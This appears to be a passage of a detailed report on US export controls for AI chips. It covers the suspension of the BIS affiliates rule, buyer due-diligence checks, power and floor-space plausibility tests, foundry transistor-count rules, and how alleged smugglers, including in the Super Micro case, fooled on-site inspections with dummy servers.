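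The method can also leave out a buyer in which a listed company has a large majority interest. In an example from the law firm Davis Polk, listed company A owns 49% of B and 40% of C, while B owns the other 60% of C. A's economic share of C is about 70%, but only its direct 40% counts, because its stake in B falls just short of the threshold. Davis Polk bases this result on OFAC's guidance, which it expects BIS to follow, though BIS had not explicitly said so. Someone could set up this structure to avoid the rule.

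### The rule's suspension

The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. After a trade agreement with China, BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025. The Federal Register notice set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, and the rule to return automatically the next day. BIS estimated that exporters would submit 245 fewer license applications during the year-long suspension.

On November 9, 2026, BIS published an extension of the suspension through January 10, 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS did not amend the rule, which will return after that date unless the agency acts again. The new date matches the end of the extended trade truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the underlying bargain: the United States suspended the rule, and China suspended export restrictions on rare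 earth minerals.

Crowell & Moring also advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues during the suspension. That advice is hard to reconcile with BIS's original notice, which suspended all of the rule's changes, including those to the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29. BIS's general guidance on red flags still applies, however, so a seller that learns of a listed company's stake cannot ignore it. If the subsidiary is buying for its listed parent, the parent is a party to the deal and the seller needs the license that the parent's listing requires.

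The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for advanced AI chips than for most other goods, because the separate rule on parents headquartered in China is still in force. It matters most when it is unclear whether that separate rule applies. For example, two listed Chinese companies might own 35% and 15% of a joint venture, while a Malaysian company owns the other half. The Malaysian company is arguably the parent, so a sale to the joint venture might need no license now but would need one if the affiliates rule returned.

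### Control without a majority

A listed company that owns 49% of a buyer's shares may still choose most of its directors. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the affiliates rule does not automatically cover such a buyer, because the rule depends on ownership and not on control. But when BIS introduced the rule, it described a significant minority stake or overlapping boards as a red flag that calls for more investigation.

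The seller should ask the buyer for its articles of association, any shareholders' agreement and its main loan agreements. These should show who can appoint or remove directors, who can veto the budget, and which lender could take the servers if the buyer missed a payment. The seller can also check the list of directors against the company register and the boards of listed companies.

None of this will reveal a private agreement that the buyer leaves out. Someone may also control a company by being its only customer or source of money, which is one reason to look at the buyer's finances even when the ownership chart seems complete.

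### Screening the names

The US government's Consolidated Screening List combines the Entity List with sanctions lists and other lists of restricted parties. The seller should check every name it has found against the list, including directors, owners, intermediate companies, freight forwarders and the end user. It should also search the original spelling of foreign names, since the same Chinese name can appear in several English forms.

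Addresses are worth screening separately from names because a company can change its name more easily than its premises. BIS has put some addresses on the Entity List without naming every company there. It is concerned about places such as the offices of company-service providers and logistics firms associated with a lot of diversion. A legitimate company can share such an address, so a match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove wrongdoing.

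A clean result means only that the names are not on the lists, which is little help in detecting a company that a smuggler formed last month. If the affiliates rule returns, the Consolidated Screening List will no longer include every foreign company the Entity List restrictions cover, because it names the listed parents but not all their subsidiaries.

### Where the money comes from

The seller should ask which account the payment will come from and refuse last-minute payments from other companies unless it can establish the reason. For a large order, it should also ask how the buyer raised the money. A bank loan, an investor's funds or a deposit from the end user would leave records, and the seller can confirm them directly with the lender or investor.

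Hao Global's payments show why a seller may need to look beyond the name on the last bank transfer. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to Hsu and his company. Covering Katy News reports that Hao Global paid its North Carolina supplier $53 million. If Hao Global paid from its own American account, the supplier would have seen an ordinary domestic payment, while Hao Global's bank could see that the money came from China.

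The supplier could still have asked how a company with no recent business came to have $53 million. Chinese funding is legal in itself, and an honest company may have Chinese investors. But if a buyer cannot explain its funding, or its lender does not confirm the explanation, the red flag remains unresolved.

### Contacting the end user

The last check is to ask the named end user whether it ordered the equipment. The seller must find the contact details itself, for example through the end user's website, a trade association or an embassy's commercial office, because the number on the purchase order may only reach the person who wrote it. BIS suggests looking for a phone number that doesn't match the country where the end user supposedly operates, which would catch a careless fraud.

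Once the seller reaches the main switchboard, it should ask for someone responsible for computing or purchasing. That person should be able to give the order's approximate quantity, delivery date and installation site without being told them first. If the seller reads out the order and asks for confirmation, an employee who knows nothing about it may agree just to end the call.

One alleged scheme failed at about the time of the supplier's compliance review. Prosecutors say that in October 2023 Tommy Shad English, claiming to act for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a California supplier for about $170 million. He signed a certification that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million. During the review in January 2024, he asked the supplier to add two associates to the emails. Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M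 Scheme* (2026) reports that the supplier noticed that one associate's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread.

Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026) reports that the manufacturer could not verify a legitimate end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through. A second order that April, for 500 servers through a different Thai company, also failed. Prosecutors charged English and two others in March 2026, and the allegations are unproven. If they are accurate, the signed certification was worthless, but asking for a real person at the end user helped stop a nine-figure order.

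The check fails if the end user has knowingly lent its name to the scheme for a fee. It can also fail if the smugglers have built a convincing website for an invented company, so the seller should run the earlier checks on the end user as well as on the buyer.

### Three companies put through the procedure

The table applies these checks to three American companies, using information that mostly became public later. "Flag" means the check would probably have raised a concern, whether or not a supplier had the information at the time. Almost all the purchases came before BIS's May 2025 guidance. The information about Janford Realtor and Earthmade Computer consists of allegations.

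| Check | Hao Global | Janford Realtor | Earthmade Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence and age | Pass: formed in 2014 | Existence: pass; age: unclear | Probably pass |
| Business history | **Flag:** inactive until October 2024 | **Flag:** real-estate name, no legitimate role in the chip industry | Probably pass: technology company |
| Premises | **Flag:** vacant suite | Unclear | Probably pass |
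| Directors and owners | Pass: Hsu was the owner | Unclear: an American agent, with another man allegedly in charge | Pass: owner known |
| Parent and control | Pass: no known Chinese parent | Unclear | Pass: no known Chinese parent |
| Restricted-party lists | Probably pass | Probably pass | Probably pass |
| Source of the money | **Flag:** over $50 million from China | **Flag:** wires to suppliers from China | **Flag:** $176 million from two shipping companies |
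| Contact with the end user | **Flag**, if the supplier had asked who would install the chips | **Flag:** allegedly fake contracts | **Flag:** allegedly false end users |

The affiliates rule would not have covered any of the three, even without the suspension, because it applies only to foreign companies. A sale between American companies is also not normally an export, so the supplier may see no need for a license. However, BIS applies several of its red flags to domestic customers too.

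Hao Global would have failed an office visit or any serious questioning about its business. It bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu went ahead even though he had acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the United States without the required licenses. Such a document can still help prosecutors prove that a buyer knew the rules. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025. The court set his sentencing for February 18, 2026, but the Justice Department does not appear to have announced the outcome.

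The Justice Department charged two other men in the same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. One of them, Benlin Yuan, ran a Virginia company, and an ownership check should have found its parent company in Beijing. But prosecutors say he organized inspections of the chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, so suppliers might never have seen his company's name. They also allege that others in the scheme used straw purchasers, who buy in their own names for someone else. An ownership check on a straw purchaser can be accurate and still miss the real buyer. Yuan and the other man, Fanyue Gong, were in custody awaiting further proceedings in December 2025.

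The name Janford Realtor should have been enough to raise questions, since property companies rarely need AI servers. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the scheme allegedly sent at least 50 H200 chips and several batches of H100s to China. The payments from China allegedly went straight to the suppliers, who could have seen where the money came from. But prosecutors accuse one of those suppliers, an Alabama man, of taking part in the scheme. A seller's checks are useless if the seller is involved, so the manufacturer would have had to check the supplier's customers itself.

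Prosecutors charged four people in the Janford case in November 2025. A year later, Faisal (2026), writing for a small technology site in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counted two guilty pleas among 11 defendants in four cases, including this one. The count does not show how many of the pleas came from Janford defendants.

**Earthmade Computer** is the hardest of the three to catch by checking the buyer. It was a California technology company with a known owner, Greg Lui, and it allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming end users in Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million. The packing list showed a shipment to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterward an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official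 that all 27 had gone to China.

Proof of delivery in Malaysia would therefore have been reassuring but irrelevant. The manufacturer needed to contact the supposed end user and ask whether it was expecting 27 servers. Earthmade's bank was better placed than the manufacturer to notice the payments of more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies normally move servers rather than pay for them. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Lui first appeared in court on October 1, 2026. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Prosecutors have not yet proved any of these charges.

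## Testing whether the declared use is plausible

A buyer with a known owner, a real office and no listed parent may still have nowhere to put the servers it has ordered. To check, the seller works out what the declared use would require and asks people other than the buyer whether those things exist. AI servers suit this check because they need a lot of electricity, which a buyer can't fake.

| What to test | What a real project should have | Who can confirm it |
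|---|---|---|
| Line of business | Earlier computing contracts, or investors who are paying for a move into computing | Past customers, investors |
| Power | An agreement for enough megawatts, starting before the servers arrive | The electricity company, the data-center landlord |
| Floor space | A lease or title for a hall that can hold and cool the servers | The landlord, the planning authority |
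| Finance | Money for the building and electricity as well as the servers | Lenders, investors |
| Staff | Engineers who have run similar equipment, or a contract with a firm that has | The engineers, the contractor |
| Customers | Signed contracts or deposits for computing time | The customers |
| Dates | A hall that will be ready when the servers arrive | The builder, recent satellite images |

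Checking the buyer's line of business is the weakest of these tests. It would have flagged Janford Realtor, but anyone can register a company with "AI" in its name. Whether the buyer intends to keep the servers also matters. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which reports on a CBS News investigation, describes Chinese-owned companies in the United States that leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. If a buyer plans to lease or sell the servers to another company, the seller needs to test that company's site.

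### How much power a $2.5 billion order needs

Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Washington Went Easy On Nvidia*. He denies the charges. An order of that size is a useful test case because the power its chips need is hard to overlook.

The Earthmade charges supply a price: 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. Nvidia's specification for its own server with eight H100 chips gives a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts. So:

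$2.5 billion / $281,000 ≈ 8,900 servers

8,900 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 91 megawatts

That covers only the servers, and cooling and other building systems need additional power. Gorilla Technology, a company planning an AI campus in Thailand, expects to need 200 megawatts in total for 150 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Rallies' *Gorilla Technology Secures 200MW AI Campus in Thailand, Targets $1.5B Revenue*. At the same ratio, a site with 91 megawatts of servers would need about 120 megawatts of power.

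These figures are estimates, and the assumptions about price and power matter quite a lot:

| Assumption | Servers for $2.5 billion | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Earthmade price, H100 server (10.2 kW) | 8,900 | **91 MW** |
| Price in Tommy Shad English's alleged order ($170 million for 750), same power | 11,000 | 112 MW |
| Earthmade price, newer B200 server (14.3 kW) | 8,900 | 127 MW |
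| Assumed price of $450,000, B200 server | 5,600 | 79 MW |
| Earthmade price, power per chip in Gorilla's plan (15.8 kW for eight chips) | 8,900 | 140 MW |

The B200 power figure is also Nvidia's stated maximum. The $450,000 price is made up to show what happens when a newer server costs more. Each newer server draws more power, but the same money buys fewer of them, so total power draw can rise or fall. A seller would know the model and price from the order and could narrow the range considerably.

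Even the wide range is enough to detect a large mismatch. A buyer with 75 megawatts under contract may have chosen efficient servers, or may not expect to run them all at full power at once, but a buyer with 5 megawatts could power only about a twentieth of the order.

The same method gives an estimate of floor space. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis housed 100,000 H100 chips in 750,000 square feet, according to a Super Micro case study that Fortune (2025) cites. That is 60 square feet per eight-chip server, so 8,900 servers would take up about 530,000 square feet, or 12 acres. This estimate is looser than the one for power because newer equipment packs more chips into each rack.

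The arithmetic is worth doing for much smaller orders too. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS's May 2025 guidance directed exporters to scrutinize data centers above 10 megawatts. At the Earthmade price, an order would have to reach about $275 million before its servers alone needed that much power. English's alleged order would have needed less than 8 megawatts, so even an order of that size could have stayed below the threshold.

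### The dispute over OBON's capacity

The best-known disagreement about such a test concerns OBON, an AI company in Thailand. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that US officials had identified gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. One criticism was that OBON lacked about 100 megawatts of data-center space. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is not a red flag.

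The reported shortfall is about as large as the entire power requirement of the $2.5 billion order above, so a rounding error or an efficient cooling system can't explain it. But a lack of space doesn't prove that OBON diverted anything.

OBON did have some capacity. In 2024 the data-center company OneAsia announced that OBON would install several "4K" clusters of H100 servers at its site in northern Bangkok, with 16,000 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Nvidia advertises roughly 4 petaflops per chip, so that is about 4,000 chips, or 500 servers drawing 5 megawatts. Structure Research's *OBON partners with OneAsia for AI initiative in Bangkok, Thailand* (2024) calls the contract "multi-megawatt", which fits one or a few clusters of that size. Filling 100 megawatts would take about 20 such clusters.

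OBON may have signed for more space since then, so the 2024 contract isn't conclusive. But a seller could start from it and ask OneAsia how many megawatts OBON has reserved, from what date, and whether other equipment already uses that capacity.

Nvidia's reply is partly right. Every new data-center company has less capacity than it plans to have, and many order chips while the building is still under construction. If sellers treated every such gap as a sign of smuggling, only established companies could buy. But a growth plan is itself a declaration. A seller that notices the plan needs 100 megawatts the buyer doesn't have can reasonably ask where the power will come from, and a real start-up should have an answer.

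### What would tell a real plan from a false one

Another Thai project shows what the answer might look like. Digital Edge, a data-center company, and the power producer B.Grimm Power are building a 100-megawatt site about 100 kilometers from Bangkok. The Portugal News (2025) reported in June that they expected to open it in the fourth quarter of 2026. Anyone can look up the partners, and TechNode Global quotes the heads of both companies on the project. A seller could ask either company to confirm a tenant's lease.

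A smaller operator can offer similar detail. Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* describes a Japanese company's plan for 587 servers near Bangkok. DataSection named the Taiwanese manufacturer, ASRock Rack, and said the servers would be for a single American customer. A press release is still only a declaration, but a verifier can check whether this one's numbers are consistent and contact the manufacturer. At 14.3 kilowatts per server, the plan needs about 8.4 megawatts.

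The most convincing evidence is money the buyer has already spent on things a smuggler wouldn't need. A smuggler can afford to rent an office, but paying for a substation in Thailand would needlessly reduce the profit. A deposit to the electricity company is therefore better evidence than a detailed business plan, provided the electricity company confirms it.

The cost of the building is a good test of the buyer's finances. TechNode Global reports that B.Grimm was considering at least $1.6 billion of further projects totaling about 200 megawatts, which comes to at least $8 million per megawatt. At that rate, housing 91 megawatts of servers would cost more than $700 million on top of the $2.5 billion. A tenant would pay rent instead, but its landlord would still have to fund the building. If a buyer has raised only enough for the servers, the seller should ask who is paying for the building.

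There must also be customers for the servers. Gorilla's own target, which may be optimistic, is revenue of $1.5 billion a year from 76,000 chips, or about $20,000 per chip. At that rate, the roughly 71,000 chips in the example would have to bring in $1.4 billion a year. OneAsia's announcement described OBON's market as government bodies and businesses, including in healthcare and education. A seller would need the names of a few of these customers and should ask how much computing they had agreed to buy.

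Delivery dates may be the most useful test of a start-up's declared use, because an honest buyer loses money when servers sit in a warehouse. If the chips could earn $1.4 billion a year, leaving them idle for six months would lose the buyer $700 million in revenue. A buyer who wants the whole order now, for a hall that will open in 18 months, should therefore be able to explain why.

Construction can be fast. Super Micro's chief executive said his company and Elon Musk finished Colossus in 122 days, while the Digital Edge project was due to take more than a year from its announcement. The seller should therefore check the site and contracts before deciding that a schedule is impossible.

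Delivering in stages would let Nvidia accept growth plans without taking them on trust. Once the first 10 megawatts were running, the seller would ship enough servers to use them, about 980 at 10.2 kilowatts each. It would ship the next batch after the landlord or electricity company confirmed more capacity. An honest start-up would lose little, and a smuggler would get at most one batch before having to produce a working data center.

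Some false plans would still pass. A buyer might operate a 10-megawatt site and use it to justify orders from several sellers that together need much more power. Each seller would see a real lease big enough for its own order. To catch this, the seller has to ask the landlord what else the buyer plans to put in the same hall, and the manufacturer has to add up the orders it receives through different resellers.

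These tests would also miss an undeclared renter. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) cites an S&P Global report that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-center capacity in Johor, Malaysia. If an operator did not declare such a tenant, its power, building and revenue would still be consistent with its declaration. Capacity at the declared site also shows only that the servers could go there. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants staged inspections of servers that had already gone elsewhere.

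Sellers also need enough staff to do this work and must be willing to act on what they find. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to a New York Times examination published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on a block list by the summer of 2025, but shipping records show that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over the next eight months. Nvidia has since promised to hire three compliance and security officers who will report to its chief executive.

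### How chip designers can mislead a foundry

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may try to design its own and have them made abroad by a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry produces dies, the small pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, and then it or a separate packaging company assembles one or more of them into a finished chip. The foundry usually relies on the designer to say what the chip can do and who will use it.

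In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, and found a die made by TSMC, the world's largest foundry. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. It notified the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had reportedly ordered dies matching the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

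A foundry knows much more about its product than a server reseller does, but TSMC could still make a die without knowing its purpose. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives several reasons. A contract may forbid the foundry from analyzing the designer's files, and even with the files it can be hard to tell how well a chip will perform. A designer can also order a modest die and have a packaging company combine it with others into a chip powerful enough to need a license.

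From October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips use) as a red flag, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A designer could therefore exceed the limits without triggering the red flag, and the foundry had no other guidance for checking the designer's claims.

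### The January 2025 presumption

BIS responded by reversing the starting assumption. Since January 2025, it has presumed that any logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) is a controlled data center chip if it is made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or if it has non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Foundries and packaging companies must follow the license requirements for such chips unless they can overcome the presumption.

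One way to do so is through the designer's status. BIS initially listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, after reviewing factors such as their compliance records. Other designers could count as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, and neither they nor their parent company was located in a restricted country. They also had to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry must complete a vetting form, and any unresolved "yes" on it is a red flag. The questions cover matters such as whether the designer is a legitimate business and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

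The alternative is to count transistors. The foundry can do this if it packages the chip itself outside the restricted countries. So can any of the 24 packaging companies that BIS initially approved. The finished chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Nobody has to count the transistors one by one. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimeter, and adds up the dies in the package. Suppose the process fits 90 million per square millimeter and the die measures 300 square millimeters:

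300 × 90 million = 27 billion transistors

A package with one die of 27 billion transistors would fall below the limit, but a package with two would have 54 billion and exceed it, so the count has to come from whoever does the packaging. The foundry knows the transistor density of its own process and can measure the die's area, so it doesn't have to rely on the designer for either number. The count is only a proxy for performance, but BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip.

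### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS narrowed the transistor route on November 19, 2026. It now excludes designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is based in, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any country in BIS country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China.

| Way to overcome the presumption | January 2025 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized designer | Available | Available |
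| Foundry packages the chip and counts the transistors | Available whatever the designer's location | **Closed** to designers with the listed country links |
| Approved packaging company counts the transistors | Available whatever the designer's location | **Closed** to designers with the listed country links |

A foundry now also needs a license to send a controlled data-center chip anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This requirement does not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule, the companion regulation that imposed the worldwide license requirement in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was then unclear which parts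 still applied.

The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. But BIS has stopped accepting a transistor count, which is evidence the designer doesn't control, for the designers it trusts least, so a Singaporean company with a small, harmless chip may now have to seek approval even though its foundry can show that the chip is small. 이 also reports concern about lost business for Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips, who cannot qualify as authorized and so need approval.

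BIS presumably accepts this drawback because a count gives no information about the customer. But the designer's status depends on its ultimate parent's location, and a Chinese company could conceal its ownership by using a nominee in Germany, whose companies can qualify as authorized. The foundry would then need to do the same ownership checks as a server seller.

That opening should soon narrow. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, an applicant can count as authorized for only 180 days from its application. To get those 180 days, a designer with a hidden parent would have to describe its ownership to BIS.

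## Inspecting the equipment on site

A buyer can have enough power and floor space for its servers and still send them to someone else, so finding out where they are requires a visit. BIS makes these visits for some exports, and some manufacturers send their own staff. But what the inspector does on site matters a lot. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the people under inspection prepared non-working copies of servers for two visits.

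### Government end-use checks

BIS does end-use checks before and after shipment. In a pre-license check, an officer visits the proposed recipient before BIS decides on a license application, to find out whether the recipient is a real business with a suitable site and a credible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer looks for the goods after delivery and asks how the recipient is using them. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates do many of these checks, and other embassy staff and agents visiting from the United States also take part. If BIS can't establish that a recipient is genuine, it can add the company to its Unverified List, which makes exporting to that company harder.

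A pre-license check normally requires a license application, but many alleged smugglers shipped to places where they didn't need a license. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that no license was needed for Malaysia or Singapore at the time of the shipments in the Los Angeles case. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced license requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. BIS can now check many more buyers before their chips are exported.

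BIS has few people to inspect equipment on site. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which includes four of those five countries. BIS conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year, while exporters ship millions of controlled items. Grunewald believes very few of the checks are routine visits to AI chip buyers. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that BIS's budget rose by 23% for fiscal year 2026, but even twice as many checks would leave most shipments unexamined.

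The public usually learns the result of a check only when it becomes part of a prosecution, as happened with the check that ALX Solutions failed in Singapore. The annual total of checks doesn't show how many recipients passed or what the officers tested before passing them.

### The staged inspections in the Super Micro case

Prosecutors unsealed their indictment on March 19, 2026. It charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker who worked for the company as a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

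The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as though for its own use. According to The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026), Bloomberg's sources identify Company-1 as OBON, the Thai company whose data-center capacity US officials had questioned. The department alleges that Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its Taiwan facilities and delivered them to Company-1, and that a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

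Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all its orders, not just the servers that prosecutors have traced to China. The U.S. Department of Justice says at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits as the orders grew, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space. A call to the supposed landlord might have revealed that the leases were false.

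For the first audit, in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). At about the same time, Nvidia reportedly asked its large distributors to confirm that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. A shareholder lawsuit, the City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), cites press reports that Super Micro was one of those distributors. Nvidia was therefore relying on companies to investigate customers whose orders they wanted to keep.

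Super Micro scheduled a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had gone to China by then. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 people to set up dummy servers in their place, with forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Gerut reports hundreds of dummy servers, but the U.S. Department of Justice refers to thousands.

Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* reports the allegation that the auditor was elsewhere "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers. Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

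In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to do a post-shipment verification. EconoTimes dates a surveillance recording to December 18, the day before the inspection. It allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers on dummy servers, some of them left over from August. During the visit, Sun allegedly called himself "Michael" and claimed to work for Company-1's law firm. The U.S. Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether the officer was deceived.

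### What Sun admitted and what remains alleged

Sun originally pleaded not guilty but changed his plea in October 2026. The Indian Express reports that he pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea doesn't mean he admitted every detail in the indictment. The newspaper cites the indictment, not anything Sun said when he pleaded guilty, for its account of the dummy servers and the false statements to the Commerce officer.

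Sun's plea also doesn't prove the case against the other two men. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026. Chang is still at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. The claims that Liaw directed the orders and that Chang chose a friendly auditor are therefore still allegations. EconoTimes reports that Sun's plea agreement requires him to testify about them if prosecutors ask.

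Reports disagree about several dates:

| Event | Reported dates | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's guilty plea | A Thursday shortly before October 11, 2026; EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12 | He pleaded guilty on October 8; the November date is an error or belongs to a later filing |
| Liaw's trial | November 2, 2026; March 2027; EconoTimes lists a court date on May 3, 2027 | The judge moved the trial from November to March; the May date may be a further postponement or another hearing |
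| Sun's sentencing | September 8, 2027 | No disagreement |

Sun pleaded guilty by October 11, when *Super Micro Computer (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026) was published, because it already reported the plea. In June, the judge postponed Liaw's trial after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the company's response could produce documents useful to the defense. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, published after Sun's plea, still gave the old November trial date.

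### What the inspectors tested

An inspector can test whether equipment is present, how many units there are, how they are labeled, whether they work, and whether they contain the same chips the seller shipped. If the allegations are right, the two later inspections covered only some of these points.

| Property | Company audit, August 2025 | Commerce inspection, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Photos and videos of servers in warehouses | An officer at the warehouse |
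| Count | 2,107 units | No published count |
| Label | No published check of serial numbers | Stickers allegedly swapped the night before |
| **Working order** | No reported test | No reported test |
| **Device identity** | No reported test | No reported test |

A metal case of the right size in a Super Micro box could fool an inspector who only counts servers and reads their labels, but it can't run a calculation. A working server is much harder to fake, although a smuggler could borrow one from somewhere else. To catch a borrowed server, the inspector has to identify the chips inside and compare them with the seller's records.

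Comparing the count with the orders could have made it more informative. At the Earthmade price, Company-1's orders would come to roughly 8,900 servers, and the count of 2,107 is less than a quarter of that. The gap doesn't prove diversion, because Company-1 kept ordering after August, its servers may have cost more, and some could have been in use elsewhere. But the auditor should have had a list of everything delivered by that date and asked to see the rest.

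Finding so many servers in warehouses should also have raised questions, because idle servers earn nothing. An honest buyer might store them for a few weeks while finishing a data hall, but it would be able to show the inspector that hall.

### How many servers to test

Testing every server in a warehouse would take too long, so the inspector tests a random sample. Suppose 5% of the units are dummies. Each unit the inspector picks has a 95% chance of being real, so the chance that 59 picks are all real is:

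0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

A sample of 59 therefore finds at least one dummy with a probability of about 95%. The number of tests needed falls quickly as the share of dummies rises:

| Share of units that are dummies | Tests needed to find at least one with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| **5%** | **59** |
| 10% | 29 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 50% | 5 |
| **100%** | **1** |

Prosecutors seem to allege that all 2,107 units in August 2025 were dummies. If so, switching on any one of them would have exposed the deception. A more careful smuggler would keep some real servers. In a separate case in Taiwan, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers entered China, EconoTimes reports. If the buyer had replaced those 74 with dummies, testing four of the 130 at random would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one dummy.

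These numbers are for large batches. In a small batch, the inspector needs to test fewer units but a larger share of the total. With 100 servers and five dummies, for example, 45 tests are enough.

The arithmetic also holds only if the inspector chooses the units. If the host chooses, it can present 59 real servers from a batch of 2,107 that contains 105 dummies, and the inspector will find none of the dummies. At the Earthmade price, the 105 missing servers would be worth about $30 million.

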